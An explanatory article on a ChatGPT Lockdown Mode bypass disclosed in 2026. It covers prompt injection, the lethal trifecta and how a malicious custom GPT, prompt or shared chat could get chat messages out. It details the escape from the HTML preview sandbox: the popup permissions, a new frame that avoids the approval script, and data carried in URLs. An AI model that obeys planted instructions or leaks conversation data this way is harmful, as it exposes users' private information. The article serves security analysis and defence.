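# The ChatGPT Lockdown Mode bypass disclosed in November 2026

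## What happened, and how can a chatbot leak a conversation?

The ChatGPT Lockdown Mode bypass was a security flaw in ChatGPT, OpenAI's AI chatbot. Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research, the threat-intelligence arm of the security company Check Point Software, found it, and Check Point published it on 5 November 2026. The flaw was in the HTML preview, a feature that displays web code from a code block as a working page inside the chat. Content in the preview could escape its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and so bypass Lockdown Mode, an optional setting meant to stop private data leaving a conversation. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported that in ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's name since July 2026 for its earlier desktop app, an attacker could receive a user's chat messages without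 the user clicking on anything. OpenAI told Check Point on 18 September 2026 that it had closed the flaw. According to Duggan's *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (2026), Check Point's report describes no use of the flaw by real attackers.

Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *У ChatGPT нашли выход из режима изоляции*, placed the weakness in the preview mechanism, and Duggan took the same view. The language model, the part of ChatGPT that reads and writes text, was not what broke. But Lockdown Mode exists because language models can't be trusted to ignore instructions from strangers. If they could, the preview would have mattered much less.

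### Why a model may obey a stranger

A language model is a program that continues text. Before it answers, the application around it combines the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, the user's latest request, and any email, document or web page the request concerns. The software splits this text into tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word, and gives them to the model as one long sequence. The model then produces its reply one token at a time.

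Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart. A mail program can display the sentence "delete all my messages" without deleting anything, because it treats the body of an email only as something to display. A language model receives the user's request and a stranger's email in the same form, and its training has taught it to act on text that reads like a request. Developers do mark where each piece of text came from, and they train models to give the user's words more weight than the words of a web page. But this is a learned tendency, and the right wording can sometimes overcome it. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison explained why in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), in a passage that *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) reproduces. He wrote that everything eventually "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", and that models cannot reliably rank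 instructions by their origin. A model that gets this right nearly every time may still be unsafe, since an attacker can send the same text to thousands of people at almost no cost.

Attacks of this kind are called prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in content that an AI model reads, and the model may follow them as if its user had given them. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* gives the example of an email with a hidden line telling whoever processes it to pass on all the contact information. The victim later asks an AI agent (an assistant that can take actions as well as answer questions) to sort the unread mail. The agent reads the hidden line along with everything else and may carry it out. The attacker does not have to guess a password or break into the mailbox, and the victim's request is reasonable.

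Nobody has a fix for prompt injection. OpenAI's help page on Lockdown Mode calls it "a challenging research problem". The Decoder, an AI news site, found that description true but incomplete, because the weakness has been well known since at least GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, attackers have often exploited it, and years of research have not fixed it. In its guidance on designing agents that resist prompt injection, OpenAI also describes a safeguard specifically for when an injection has already worked, or "those cases in which the agent is convinced".

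### How a stranger's content reaches the user

Emails and web pages are well-known ways to get malicious instructions into a chatbot. Check Point said the Lockdown Mode bypass could start with a malicious prompt, a malicious GPT or a shared chat, depending on the scenario.

The prompt is the simplest of these. People copy ready-made prompts from websites and social media to try to get better answers, and a user who pastes one into ChatGPT without reading it closely is giving it a stranger's instructions.

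A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has configured with their own instructions and can share with others. A teacher might make one that drills French verbs, or a company one that answers questions about its products. The maker's instructions apply from the first message, and the user does not normally see them. This makes an attack through a custom GPT easier than one by email. The attacker does not have to hide a line in a document and hope that an assistant reads it, because the victim has chosen to talk to the attacker's chatbot, and whatever the victim types goes into the same conversation as the attacker's instructions. Check Point used a custom GPT to demonstrate chat theft. The GPT sent messages to a server that the researchers controlled while the victim was just talking to it. Brinsa (2026) writes in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* that the victim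 "saw nothing and approved nothing".

Check Point Research had already warned of this route in March 2026. In *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), which covered an earlier and separate flaw, it wrote that a backdoored GPT could obtain user data without the user's knowledge or consent. At the end of September 2026, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Hackers host fake ChatGPT model on its official website* that criminals had used a custom GPT to lead visitors to a fake CAPTCHA, an imitation of the test that websites use to tell people from bots, and from there to malware. That scheme aimed to infect computers and is not evidence that anyone used the flaw Check Point reported. It does show that attackers see some value in a lure on ChatGPT's own website, where a user who checks the address will find nothing wrong with it.

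A shared chat, finally, is a ChatGPT conversation published at a link that other people can open, usually to show a colleague a useful answer. The link leads to the real ChatGPT site, but the person who shared the conversation chose its contents, which can include web code for the HTML preview. Mukul Goyal, a security researcher, described a different flaw in the same preview a week before Check Point's publication. He told The Hacker News that an attacker could create a malicious conversation, publish it with the normal sharing feature and send the link to someone else. The recipient does not need a ChatGPT account to open it, and Duggan advises readers not to treat a shared conversation as a safe document.

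### How the data get out

A model that follows a planted instruction does limited harm if its reply goes only to the user. To steal private data, the attacker also needs data exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of that data to someone outside. The transfer can look like ordinary web traffic, and the standard example uses just a web address.

Suppose a user has told an assistant that she is seeing a heart specialist on Tuesday. An attacker's planted instruction gets the assistant to request a picture from the attacker's website, at an address containing the words "heart specialist Tuesday". Web addresses often carry text like this; search engines receive the words of a query the same way. The attacker's server may send back a picture or an error message, but either way it has already received the private text in the request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link*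 (2026) explains that opening any link sends the website the full address, and that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. The attacker can then read the private text in the log.

Encryption doesn't help, because the attacker is at the receiving end of the connection. The user may not notice the leak if the visible reply looks normal. One of OpenAI's defences, Safe Url, therefore tries to detect when a request would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and prompts the agent to find another way. Safe Url doesn't prevent the injection itself.

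In the example, the user did not click on anything. Security researchers call an attack zero-click when it needs no click or approval from the victim beyond ordinary use. The victim in Check Point's demonstration had opened a malicious GPT and was chatting with it, but chatting is ordinary use of ChatGPT, and the usual advice about not clicking on suspicious links would not have helped.

An assistant that can display working web pages has another possible way to leak data, because a web page can contain code that contacts other computers without any further action by the model. Developers run such untrusted code in a sandbox, a restricted environment without access to the application around it. According to The Hacker News, the sandbox around ChatGPT's HTML preview kept the page away from the app's cookies and local storage, where web applications keep data such as proof that a user has logged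 in. It also stopped the page from communicating with outside sites unless the user agreed. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement for Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for writing and code, and for the apps that run inside ChatGPT, where the sandbox can detect unexpected communications and ask the user for consent. Check Point found a way around the restriction on outside communication, which is the more important protection against exfiltration.

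### The lethal trifecta

Willison's essay of June 2025 gave a name to the combination that makes such thefts possible. An AI system has the "lethal trifecta" when it has

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images that an attacker controls to reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally, in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

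The mailbox holds private data, any stranger can send a message to it, and the agent that sorts the mail can send mail or open a web address.

The claim that the theft needs every item on the list is easiest to check by removing them one at a time. Without private data, the attacker can still plant an instruction and receive a message, but the message contains nothing worth stealing. Without untrusted content, the system has secrets and a way to send them, but no outsider can tell it to do so. It might still send something to the wrong place by mistake, which is a different problem. Without external communication, the attacker may still mislead the model, and the user may get a strange or false answer, but the attacker learns nothing from it.

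Removing any one of the three would be enough, but some are harder to give up than others. Access to private data is one of the most common reasons to give an assistant tools, as Willison noted. Untrusted content covers nearly everything the user did not write, so an assistant without it could not summarise a web page or read an incoming email. When OpenAI extended Lockdown Mode to personal accounts in June 2026, Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, argued that the ability to send data out is by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system much less useful. He also liked that the restrictions looked deterministic, meaning that ordinary software applies a fixed rule with the same result every time. If a second AI model judged whether each request was safe, an attacker could try to fool that model too, whereas a fixed rule against contacting outside servers holds even if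 the assistant has been tricked.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes Lockdown Mode as limiting or turning off certain features that connect ChatGPT to the web or to external services. Prompt injections can still reach ChatGPT. For example, according to OpenAI's help page, an injection in an uploaded file or a saved copy of a web page can affect the behaviour or accuracy of a reply.

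The trifecta is a good guide to data theft but a poor one to other harms, since an agent that cannot send anything out might still follow a planted instruction to delete a file or give its user bad advice. It is also hard to apply in practice, which turned out to be the relevant problem for ChatGPT. In a real product, "the ability to communicate externally" is spread over many features, including live browsing, images that load from the web, connections to other services, and code that runs in a page, so a developer cannot switch it off in one place. Willison's argument holds if the developer closes all of these routes. If one stays open, the attacker still has all three parts of the trifecta, and a user who believes the way out is shut may type in things that she would otherwise have kept to herself. Duggan sees a pattern across AI assistants in 2026 in which each new capability, such as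 a page preview or the use of outside tools, gives data another possible way out, and the developer has to extend the security setting to cover it.

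## What did Lockdown Mode promise, and did it cover the HTML preview?

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026. At first it was available only to organisations on ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Teachers. An administrator created a role for it in the workspace settings and assigned people to that role. OpenAI planned to offer the mode to consumers within months, and on 4 June it began extending the mode to personal accounts and "self-serve" ChatGPT Business accounts, which companies can set up themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for that day list it as available to all logged-in users. The Hacker News dates the introduction to June, which is right for personal users, but enterprise customers had already had it for nearly four months.

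### Whom OpenAI meant it for

In February OpenAI aimed the mode at people with unusually strict security needs, such as company leaders and the security staff of well-known organisations, and said most users did not need it. The broader June wording mentioned both people with higher security needs and "moments when users are willing to trade" some features for stricter protection, so a person might turn the mode on for an afternoon's work on a contract and then turn it off. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, stayed closer to the February version. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted on his link blog, he recommended the mode to people at elevated risk because of who they are, what they work on or the kind of data they handle.

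Personal accounts were also beginning to hold more sensitive data. According to its release notes, OpenAI began letting American Pro subscribers connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT in May 2026, and began letting American users connect their health records in July.

Willison concluded from the launch that if ChatGPT needs a lockdown mode, its default settings do not robustly protect against a sufficiently determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI did not say this, but it conceded in February that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address the risks of some network features. The same day it launched Lockdown Mode, it also introduced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for those features. The label warns users about a feature and lets them decide whether to use it, whereas Lockdown Mode removes or restricts the feature.

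Two other ChatGPT settings are easy to confuse with Lockdown Mode. Advanced Account Security, from April 2026, makes it harder for an intruder to sign in to someone's account. Locked chats, from October 2026, hide chosen conversations behind a PIN or the device's authentication. OpenAI does not describe either as limiting what a chat can send out.

### What it turns off

According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the mode is meant to help prevent the last stage of data theft by prompt injection, in which private data is sent to the attacker, by limiting outbound network requests. The table lists the restrictions given on that page at the end of October 2026. Browsing is the only feature for which OpenAI explains in detail how data could leave; the other entries in the last column follow from how the features work.

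| Feature | What Lockdown Mode does | The route out that this closes |
|---|---|---|
| Live web browsing | Limits ChatGPT to cached pages, which are stored copies | A request to an attacker's website with private text in the address |
| Images | Stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web; it may not show images in ordinary replies | A request for a picture on the attacker's server |
| Deep Research, which searches the web at length and writes a report | Turns it off | A long series of live requests, made while the model is reading strangers' pages |
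| Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Turns it off | Anything the agent could open, type or submit on a site |
| Canvas networking | Stops users from allowing code made in Canvas to reach the network | Code that contacts an outside server |
| File downloads | Stops ChatGPT from downloading files for data analysis | A download request to an address that carries private text |
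| Apps, which connect ChatGPT to services such as email | Depends on the type of account | A message or change that an attacker can see, or a live request to an outside service |

When ChatGPT browses in Lockdown Mode, it reads from a private store of web pages instead of contacting live sites, and OpenAI says that "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network". If a planted instruction tells ChatGPT to open an address containing private text, the attacker's server therefore receives nothing, whether or not the store holds a copy of the page. Because of this restriction, search results may be out of date, incomplete or missing.

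The image restriction works on the same principle, since loading a picture from someone else's server means requesting it from an address. It does not affect pictures that the user uploads, and ChatGPT can still generate new ones.

The label "File downloads" is ambiguous. The restriction applies to files that ChatGPT fetches to analyse, and users can still upload the same files themselves. OpenAI does not say it stops people from saving files from a web page, so the mode should not be mistaken for protection against malware.

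Outside Lockdown Mode, code made in Canvas, the workspace for writing and code, can reach the network if the user agrees. In Lockdown Mode, the user can't allow this. A consent dialog protects people who can tell a harmful request from a harmless one, but an attacker who controls the code will try to make the request look harmless.

### What "deterministic" means

OpenAI wrote in February that Lockdown Mode "deterministically disables" certain tools. Willison liked these fixed rules, which don't depend on the model's judgement. If Deep Research is off, the model can't use it even if an attacker persuades it to try.

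ChatGPT's other defences, such as the model's training and OpenAI's monitoring, can miss an attack. OpenAI keeps them under Lockdown Mode and adds the fixed rules.

The same idea helps explain why the mode limits some features and removes others. Browsing can continue in a reduced form because, with a cache, OpenAI can guarantee that no request goes out. OpenAI turned features off where it could not offer "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety". It did not discuss the features individually, but Deep Research and Agent Mode are the obvious candidates, since both are of little use without live web access.

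Each restriction in Lockdown Mode can be deterministic while the protection as a whole is incomplete. A rule about Canvas is certain to apply to Canvas, but it has no effect on another feature that can also run code. As of late October, OpenAI did not use the word "deterministic" on its help page. It wrote that the mode aims to "substantially reduce" the risk of data theft through prompt injection.

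### Apps, and who decides about them

On personal and self-serve Business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to external services, and stops apps from making changes in them, when either would conflict with its protections. OpenAI does not define what counts as a conflict, but it gives two examples of connected features that stop working, shopping agents and Finances, where users link their bank accounts.

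In managed workspaces, however, which an organisation's administrators run, Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off every app. OpenAI said some critical work depends on apps, so administrators choose which apps, and which actions within each app, are available to members in Lockdown Mode.

To help administrators choose, OpenAI ranks the risks. It recommends against enabling untrusted apps at all, and against "write actions" (actions that change something in the connected service) unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker would not see the result. For example, an assistant might be allowed to comment on a document that people outside the company can read. A planted instruction could get it to put confidential text in a comment, which the attacker could read by opening the document. The data would leave through a trusted service, without any request to a suspicious server.

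Reading from a trusted app is less dangerous as a way for data to escape, because it leaves nothing behind for an attacker to find. But it brings more private data into the conversation, where a different feature might leak it. OpenAI ranks it in the middle, along with searches of an index that the organisation's administrators maintain. Those searches avoid some live requests but can still expose sensitive information.

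Two employees in Lockdown Mode may therefore have different outbound routes available, depending on what their administrators have allowed. But if one role gives a member a feature and a Lockdown Mode role restricts it, the restriction applies, and a workspace owner has to remove the member from the Lockdown Mode role to restore access.

### What it leaves alone

Lockdown Mode does not block prompt injections themselves, file uploads or the sharing of conversations, and it does not change whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models. Of the three parts of Willison's trifecta, it leaves the user's private data and untrusted content in place and acts almost entirely on external communication.

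Lockdown Mode also leaves memory unchanged. This feature carries details from earlier chats into later ones. According to the release notes, by June 2026 OpenAI was rolling out a version that updates automatically and keeps the details ChatGPT selects as most important. A conversation in Lockdown Mode can therefore contain personal facts the user never typed into it.

A shared chat was one of the entry points Check Point described. Lockdown Mode requires a signed-in account, so someone who opens a shared chat without signing in can't turn it on.

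Lockdown Mode also does not change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Developers can give Codex access to the internet and limit it to particular sites, and OpenAI labels that setting "Elevated Risk". The separation between chat and Codex was probably clearer in February than it is now. Since July 2026, OpenAI's new desktop app has combined ordinary chat, Codex and an agent called Work, so a user may turn on Lockdown Mode and then switch, in the same app, to a tool whose network access the mode does not affect.

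Users of personal and self-serve Business accounts can also turn the mode off for one chat, either from a label beside the message box on the web or from the chat's menu. Someone who needs a current train timetable, for example, doesn't have to drop the protection everywhere. However, having the mode on for the account doesn't show that it was on in a particular conversation.

OpenAI states on the help page that the mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen". It lists three possible sources of remaining risk: enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of capabilities, and newly discovered techniques. The Check Point flaw fits the third well and arguably the second too. But OpenAI updated the page in late October, more than five weeks after it closed the flaw, so users may not have had the same warning while the flaw was open.

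OpenAI's earlier statements were cautious too. In its February announcement it wrote of reducing risk, and in June of reducing the ways an attack could cause information to leave a conversation. Some readers probably came away with a stronger impression. In June, The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* described the mode as shutting down the pathways for exfiltration, though it also said injections would still happen.

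### Where the HTML preview fits in

OpenAI launched the HTML preview on 19 February 2026, six days after it announced Lockdown Mode, so it could hardly have included the preview in its February list of restrictions. The preview added another place where code influenced by a stranger could try to contact an outside server. OpenAI still left it out in June, more than three months after the launch, when it restated the restrictions for personal users. The preview was also missing from the help page in late October, after OpenAI had fixed the flaw.

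Brinsa's *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open*, published on 18 November, centres on this omission. He checked OpenAI's published restrictions and found no HTML previews among them. This was thirteen days after Check Point's disclosure, so OpenAI had apparently not added the preview to that list in response. But the items he gives match the February announcement with its June update, not the help page. It is unclear whether OpenAI has revised the help page since the disclosure.

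A feature's absence from the list is not strong evidence that Lockdown Mode leaves it unrestricted. OpenAI does not present the list as a complete inventory of ChatGPT, and other features are missing as well. On 7 October 2026, for example, it introduced replies that can contain interactive elements such as calculators and games. OpenAI updated the help page later that month without indicating how Lockdown Mode treats these replies. The mode may well restrict features that OpenAI has not listed, but users cannot tell from the page whether it does.

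#### From Canvas to code blocks

The omission is more striking next to the entry for Canvas. OpenAI's February diagram of Lockdown Mode included web access through Canvas among the connections that the mode restricts, so the company plainly regarded code as a way for data to leave a conversation. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI removed Canvas from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, and from GPT-5.5 Thinking. According to the release notes, ChatGPT would now handle writing and coding directly in its replies, through "writing blocks and code blocks". Paying customers could keep using Canvas for a limited time through older models, until OpenAI retired those.

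Lockdown Mode reached personal accounts one week later. Its published restrictions covered network access from Canvas, which free users could apparently no longer open, but did not mention code blocks, where everyone on the default model now got their code. OpenAI may have forgotten about the preview, or it may have applied the Canvas rule to code blocks without updating the text. Either way, the list was out of date, because it still included Canvas networking in late October, five months after the move.

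#### The warning in Check Point's figure

Check Point's own material hints that Lockdown Mode had some effect in the HTML preview. The Greek news site iGuRu published a Greek text of the company's announcement, *Κενό ασφαλείας στο ChatGPT* (2026), with two of its images. The first is captioned as a Lockdown Mode warning about an attempt to reach an external resource, and the second shows an HTML page preview inside ChatGPT. If the warning appeared in the preview, OpenAI had connected the two features and the researchers bypassed an existing barrier. If it appeared elsewhere, the preview may have had only its own safeguards, which applied whether or not Lockdown Mode was on.

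The caption does not make clear where the warning appeared, but other evidence suggests it was in the preview. Both images directly follow the paragraph about how content escaped from the preview. Duggan, who read Check Point's full report, writes that the preview caught requests for outside resources and turned them into dialogs asking for the user's approval, so a warning would be expected at that point. He also treats Lockdown Mode's protections as among those the content escaped, which makes most sense if they applied inside the preview.

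There are also reasons to doubt that Lockdown Mode covered the preview. The images appear under a heading about what Lockdown Mode is and why it matters, so the first may only illustrate the setting in general. A blocked request from Canvas could conceivably produce a similar warning. The Hacker News describes the two protections separately, saying that the preview's sandbox prevented outside communication without the user's consent and that Lockdown Mode limited outbound requests. Eli Smadja, Check Point's head of research, told the site that a weakness in "another application feature" had opened a path around the mode's security boundary. That phrase would fit at least as well if the mode had never covered the preview.

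The warning probably came from the preview, but the published evidence does not show this. It is also unclear what the warning allowed. In Lockdown Mode, OpenAI removed the user's option to approve network access in Canvas. Published descriptions of the preview mention dialogs that ask for approval, but they do not establish whether Lockdown Mode refused those requests automatically. If it did not, a user in Lockdown Mode could have let a page in the preview contact an outside server by approving a request, even without the flaw Check Point found.

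## How did content get out of the preview's sandbox?

Content got out through a popup, a new window or tab that a web page opens. OpenAI wanted the preview to open popups only with the user's approval, but it relied on a script inside the page to ask for it. The browser's rules for the preview allowed popups, and Check Point's researchers found a way to open one that the script did not control.

OpenAI combined its safeguards incorrectly. The browser followed web standards, so browser makers had no bug to fix. The same standards apply in ChatGPT Classic because OpenAI built it with Electron, a framework that packages web code as desktop software with a browser engine to run it. According to The Hacker News, the underlying problem was not limited to the desktop app.

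### What a frame sandbox does

A frame is a web page embedded in another web page, such as a map on a restaurant's site or an advert on a newspaper's. The people who run the outer page often don't control what is in the frame. Unless they restrict the frame, the page inside it can run code and open windows much as any other page can.

A developer can restrict a frame by sandboxing it. *The iframe element*, part of WHATWG's standard for HTML, the language of web pages, sets the rules. A page in a sandboxed frame cannot run scripts (the programs that make a page interactive), submit forms or open popups, among other things, unless the developer lists a permission for that action. WebKit, the project behind Safari's engine, has a demonstration page in which framed pages attempt these actions. Each action fails by default and works once the frame has the matching permission.

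Under WHATWG's *Living Standard*, a browser starts with every sandbox restriction in force and lifts only those covered by the permissions the developer lists. If the developer forgets an ability, it stays forbidden. Granting too much is more dangerous, and some permissions are riskier together than apart. For example, WHATWG warns that a page from the same site as the page around it can remove its own sandbox if it may both run scripts and keep its identity as part of that site.

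If a frame has a sound set of permissions, code inside it cannot change them. When the code tries to open a window, the browser checks for the required permission and refuses if it is missing, however the code is written and even if its author is hostile.

The sandbox also stops the page from reading stored data. Browsers normally let a page read the cookies and local storage of the site it came from. *Content-Security-Policy*, an article on the web developer reference site MDN, explains that a browser treats a sandboxed page as belonging to no site unless the developer permits otherwise. Such a page could not read ChatGPT's cookies even if it came from OpenAI's servers.

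However, none of the restrictions in WHATWG's list stops a page from contacting other servers. A sandboxed page that can't read cookies may still leak data by loading a picture from an outside website. Developers who want to prevent this have to add another safeguard, such as a content security policy, which is a browser-enforced list of the sources from which a page may load content.

### The preview's safeguards

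ChatGPT's HTML preview lets users try out things they ask for, such as a loan calculator, in the chat. To do this, the preview has to run scripts, which may come from a stranger who planted instructions in the conversation. OpenAI evidently saw this danger, because it gave the preview several layers of protection.

Brinsa describes the sandbox as two frames, one inside the other. They separated the page from ChatGPT's main interface and stored data.

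This separation does less to protect the conversation itself. The model writes the preview's code, so it can put text from the conversation into the page without the page reading anything from the app. OpenAI therefore also had to control what the page could send.

Scripts that OpenAI added to the preview showed the approval dialogs for outside requests. They also intercepted attempts to open a new window, because a browser has to contact a server before it can show a page from that server.

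OpenAI probably had a second, browser-enforced limit on outside requests. In its account of the other preview flaw, which Goyal described, The Hacker News mentions that ChatGPT had a content security policy as well as a sandbox. Such a policy would help explain why Check Point opened a popup instead of having the page contact a server directly. This is an inference, because the published accounts of Check Point's work describe only the scripts.

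### Two permissions for popups

Both permissions at issue concern popups. One allows a sandboxed page to open them. Without it, according to MDN, a popup "will silently fail", so no window appears and the user sees no error. Running scripts requires a separate permission, so OpenAI could have had working calculators and games in the preview without allowing popups.

The other permission, `allow-popups-to-escape-sandbox`, lets a popup from a sandboxed frame open as an ordinary window. Without it, the popup would normally have the same restrictions as the frame.

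| Permissions the frame has | What happens when a page in the frame tries to open a window |
|---|---|
| Neither | The browser does not open it |
| Popups only | The window opens with the frame's restrictions |
| Popups and escape | The window opens without the frame's restrictions |

In *Intent to Implement*, West (2015) proposed that Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, add a permission for pages opened from a sandbox to escape its restrictions. A Google team working against malicious advertising wanted to put adverts in sandboxed frames, but pages opened from those adverts inherited the restrictions. A customer who clicked on an advert for shoes would arrive at a shop whose checkout might not work. The new permission would let the shop open normally while the advert stayed restricted.

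West also mentioned CodePen, a site where people publish small pieces of web code that visitors can run. CodePen is a closer match for the HTML preview because it also runs code from strangers. West reported that such sites wanted to sandbox this code but still let it open normal windows.

In both of West's cases, the sandbox protects the surrounding site from the content of the frame. The newspaper does not want an advert to take over its page, but it loses nothing if the advert opens a shop in another window, because the advert contains none of the newspaper's private information. The HTML preview's sandbox was supposed to do something more difficult, which was to keep content in, because that content might include a private conversation. A permission that is reasonable for an advert therefore undermined the preview, even though both involve untrusted code in a frame.

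OpenAI may have granted both permissions so that links would work once a user approved them. Web pages often contain links that open in a new tab. If the page itself opens the tab after the user agrees, the browser has to allow popups. If the popup keeps the sandbox's restrictions, the linked site may not work properly. Someone who saw the approval dialog as the real safeguard could have considered both permissions harmless.

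### A script that covered only one page

A page usually opens a window by calling a function that the browser provides. Duggan writes that ChatGPT replaced this function in the preview with one that showed the user a dialog to approve or refuse the window.

But each frame has its own copy of the browser's functions. ChatGPT had replaced the preview page's copy, but code in that page could add another frame, as web code often does. The new frame came with the original function, which required no approval. When the researchers used it, the only remaining check was the browser's, which the preview passed because it had permission to open popups and free them from the sandbox. Check Point's Smadja told The Hacker News that "the underlying sandbox permissions still allowed popups".

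An office telephone is a rough comparison. Suppose a company wants to approve every outside call visitors make, so it modifies the phone in the visitors' room to ring reception first. The line itself can still reach any number, so a visitor who plugs in an unmodified phone can call out without reception knowing. Blocking outside calls on the line would have stopped this, whichever phone the visitor used.

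The approval script could not serve as a security boundary for popups because it ran inside the page it was supposed to control. Untrusted code could open a window by a route where the script was absent, without having to defeat the script or trick the user into clicking "allow".

The script was deterministic, the quality Willison liked in Lockdown Mode. But an attacker could bypass it, and a fixed rule protects the user only when every attack has to go through it.

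The approval script still had some use. Most pages in the preview are not hostile, and when one links to an outside site, a dialog shows the user where the link leads. The script could also stop a careless attacker. The mistake was to make it the only barrier. The preview had several layers of protection, which should help because one can hold if another fails, but the browser's layer was switched off for popups, so no other protection remained if the script failed.

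OpenAI could have tried to repair the script by making it modify every new frame too. It would then have had to anticipate every way a page can obtain an unmodified function, and an attacker would need only one that it had missed. The browser's check is better placed because it applies whenever a page tries to open a window, from any frame and with any copy of the function.

### Why Lockdown Mode did not apply to the new window

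OpenAI built Lockdown Mode as a set of restrictions on particular features, so it doesn't block everything the user's computer might send. This matters because the preview runs on that computer.

When ChatGPT browses the web, OpenAI's servers load the pages, so OpenAI can limit them to cached pages. The HTML preview runs on the user's device. If a page in the preview opens a window, the device contacts the website over the user's own internet connection, as it does when the user types an address. The request does not have to pass through the servers where OpenAI restricts browsing.

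Instead, a restriction on the device would have had to stop the popup window. The published safeguards on the device were the frames and the approval script, but the popup opened outside the frames and avoided the script. OpenAI's scripts were not present in the popup, so they could not catch further requests from it. Smadja told The Hacker News that content opened this way was "no longer subject to the same sandbox restrictions", and that this provided a way around Lockdown Mode.

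It is still uncertain whether Lockdown Mode added its own restrictions to the preview. Any it did add applied only to content inside the preview, and the new window was outside it. A user who had turned on the mode, and given up live browsing and Deep Research to do so, was therefore no safer from this popup.

The popup's content left the preview's sandbox but did not become part of ChatGPT. The browser treated it like an ordinary website in an ordinary window, and browsers keep one website from reading another's cookies. An attacker who wanted the user's login data would therefore need to ask for it, as the fake login page in one of Check Point's scenarios did. In Goyal's flaw, by contrast, the attacker's code ran as part of ChatGPT's own site, with access to the victim's logged-in session. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two were different vulnerabilities in the same component.

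A window free of the sandbox was still enough to defeat the purpose of Lockdown Mode. The attacker also controlled the window's contents, and the next section describes how that control could be used further.

### Why removing the permissions closes the route

Duggan reports that OpenAI removed both permissions from the outer of the preview's two frames. This also restricts the inner frame and any frame that untrusted code might add inside it, because browsers apply the restrictions of every surrounding frame to a nested page, in addition to those of its own frame.

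A page inside nested frames has an ability only if every frame around it grants that ability. WHATWG gives the example of a page inside two frames. The outer frame permits forms but not scripts, and the inner frame permits scripts but not forms, so the page can neither run scripts nor submit forms.

This rule also shows that both frames must have had both permissions before the repair, since the popup needed them to open and escape. OpenAI could therefore close the route by changing the outer frame alone. Code in the preview can still add a frame that comes with an unmodified function for opening windows, but the browser now refuses the function's requests.

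Removing only the escape permission would not have been enough to keep data in. Popups would then have opened with the sandbox's restrictions, which would have made them less useful for some attacks. But those restrictions do not block contact with servers, and opening a window at an outside address sends a request there. Removing the popup permission matters more, because without it no popup opens and the escape permission has no effect. Removing both is still sensible, so that someone who later restores popups for convenience does not also restore the escape by accident.

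By removing the permission to open popups, OpenAI may also have stopped the preview from following links that start other programs on the user's computer, such as a mail program. Under WHATWG's rules, a sandboxed page with that permission can follow such links, so the preview lost this ability unless OpenAI had granted it through another permission.

A small drawback of the repair is that links meant to open in a new tab no longer work by themselves in the preview. OpenAI could still offer them safely by having the preview pass the address to ChatGPT's main page, which could show a dialog asking the user before it opens the window. Code in the preview could not alter the dialog, which would be outside the sandbox, or avoid it by adding a frame, because the browser would block any window the preview tried to open directly.

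## What could an attacker take, and what did the victim have to do?

Check Point demonstrated four uses of the popup. In one, a malicious custom GPT sent chat messages to the researchers' server without the user noticing. The other three relied on deceiving the user. One showed a fake ChatGPT update that offered malware, another forced a sign-out that could lead to a false login page, and the third used a window with ChatGPT's icon for phishing (tricking people into giving up private information). Duggan writes that Check Point made a video of each, but he had not watched them.

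The phrase "Without User Interaction" in The Hacker News's headline is accurate for the message theft in ChatGPT Classic. The fake update and the false login page required the victim to act, and in a web browser even the popup needed a click.

The table covers both settings. Published accounts give a specific delivery route only for the message theft and the browser download. For the rest, the table lists all three entry points that Check Point named.

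| Scenario | Delivery | App or browser | What the victim had to do | What was at risk | Shown or only possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent transfer of chat messages | Malicious custom GPT | ChatGPT Classic | Chat with the GPT; no click | Messages in the conversation, perhaps with text from files | Shown |
| Transfer of chat messages | Prompt, custom GPT or shared chat | Browser | Click inside the preview | Messages in the conversation, perhaps with text from files | Possible, since the flaw also existed there |
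| Fake ChatGPT update | Prompt, custom GPT or shared chat | ChatGPT Classic | Click a download link | The computer, if the victim opened the file | Shown |
| Malware download | Shared chat, with no account needed | Browser | Click inside the preview | The computer, if the victim opened the file | Described as possible |
| Forced sign-out and false login page | Prompt, custom GPT or shared chat | ChatGPT Classic | Enter login details on the false page | The password, and through it the account | Sign-out shown; accounts differ on the login page |
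| Phishing with other content | Prompt, custom GPT or shared chat | ChatGPT Classic | Trust the window and do what it asked | Whatever the victim typed in | Shown |

### Sending messages out

The most serious demonstration, message theft, took place in ChatGPT Classic. *ChatGPTs ekstra sikkerhed er usikker* (Allan, 2026) reports that an attacker could steal messages even with Lockdown Mode on.

The GPT already had the messages and only needed a way to send them without the user's approval. The popup provided one because the request for its page can carry text, like the picture request in the heart specialist example.

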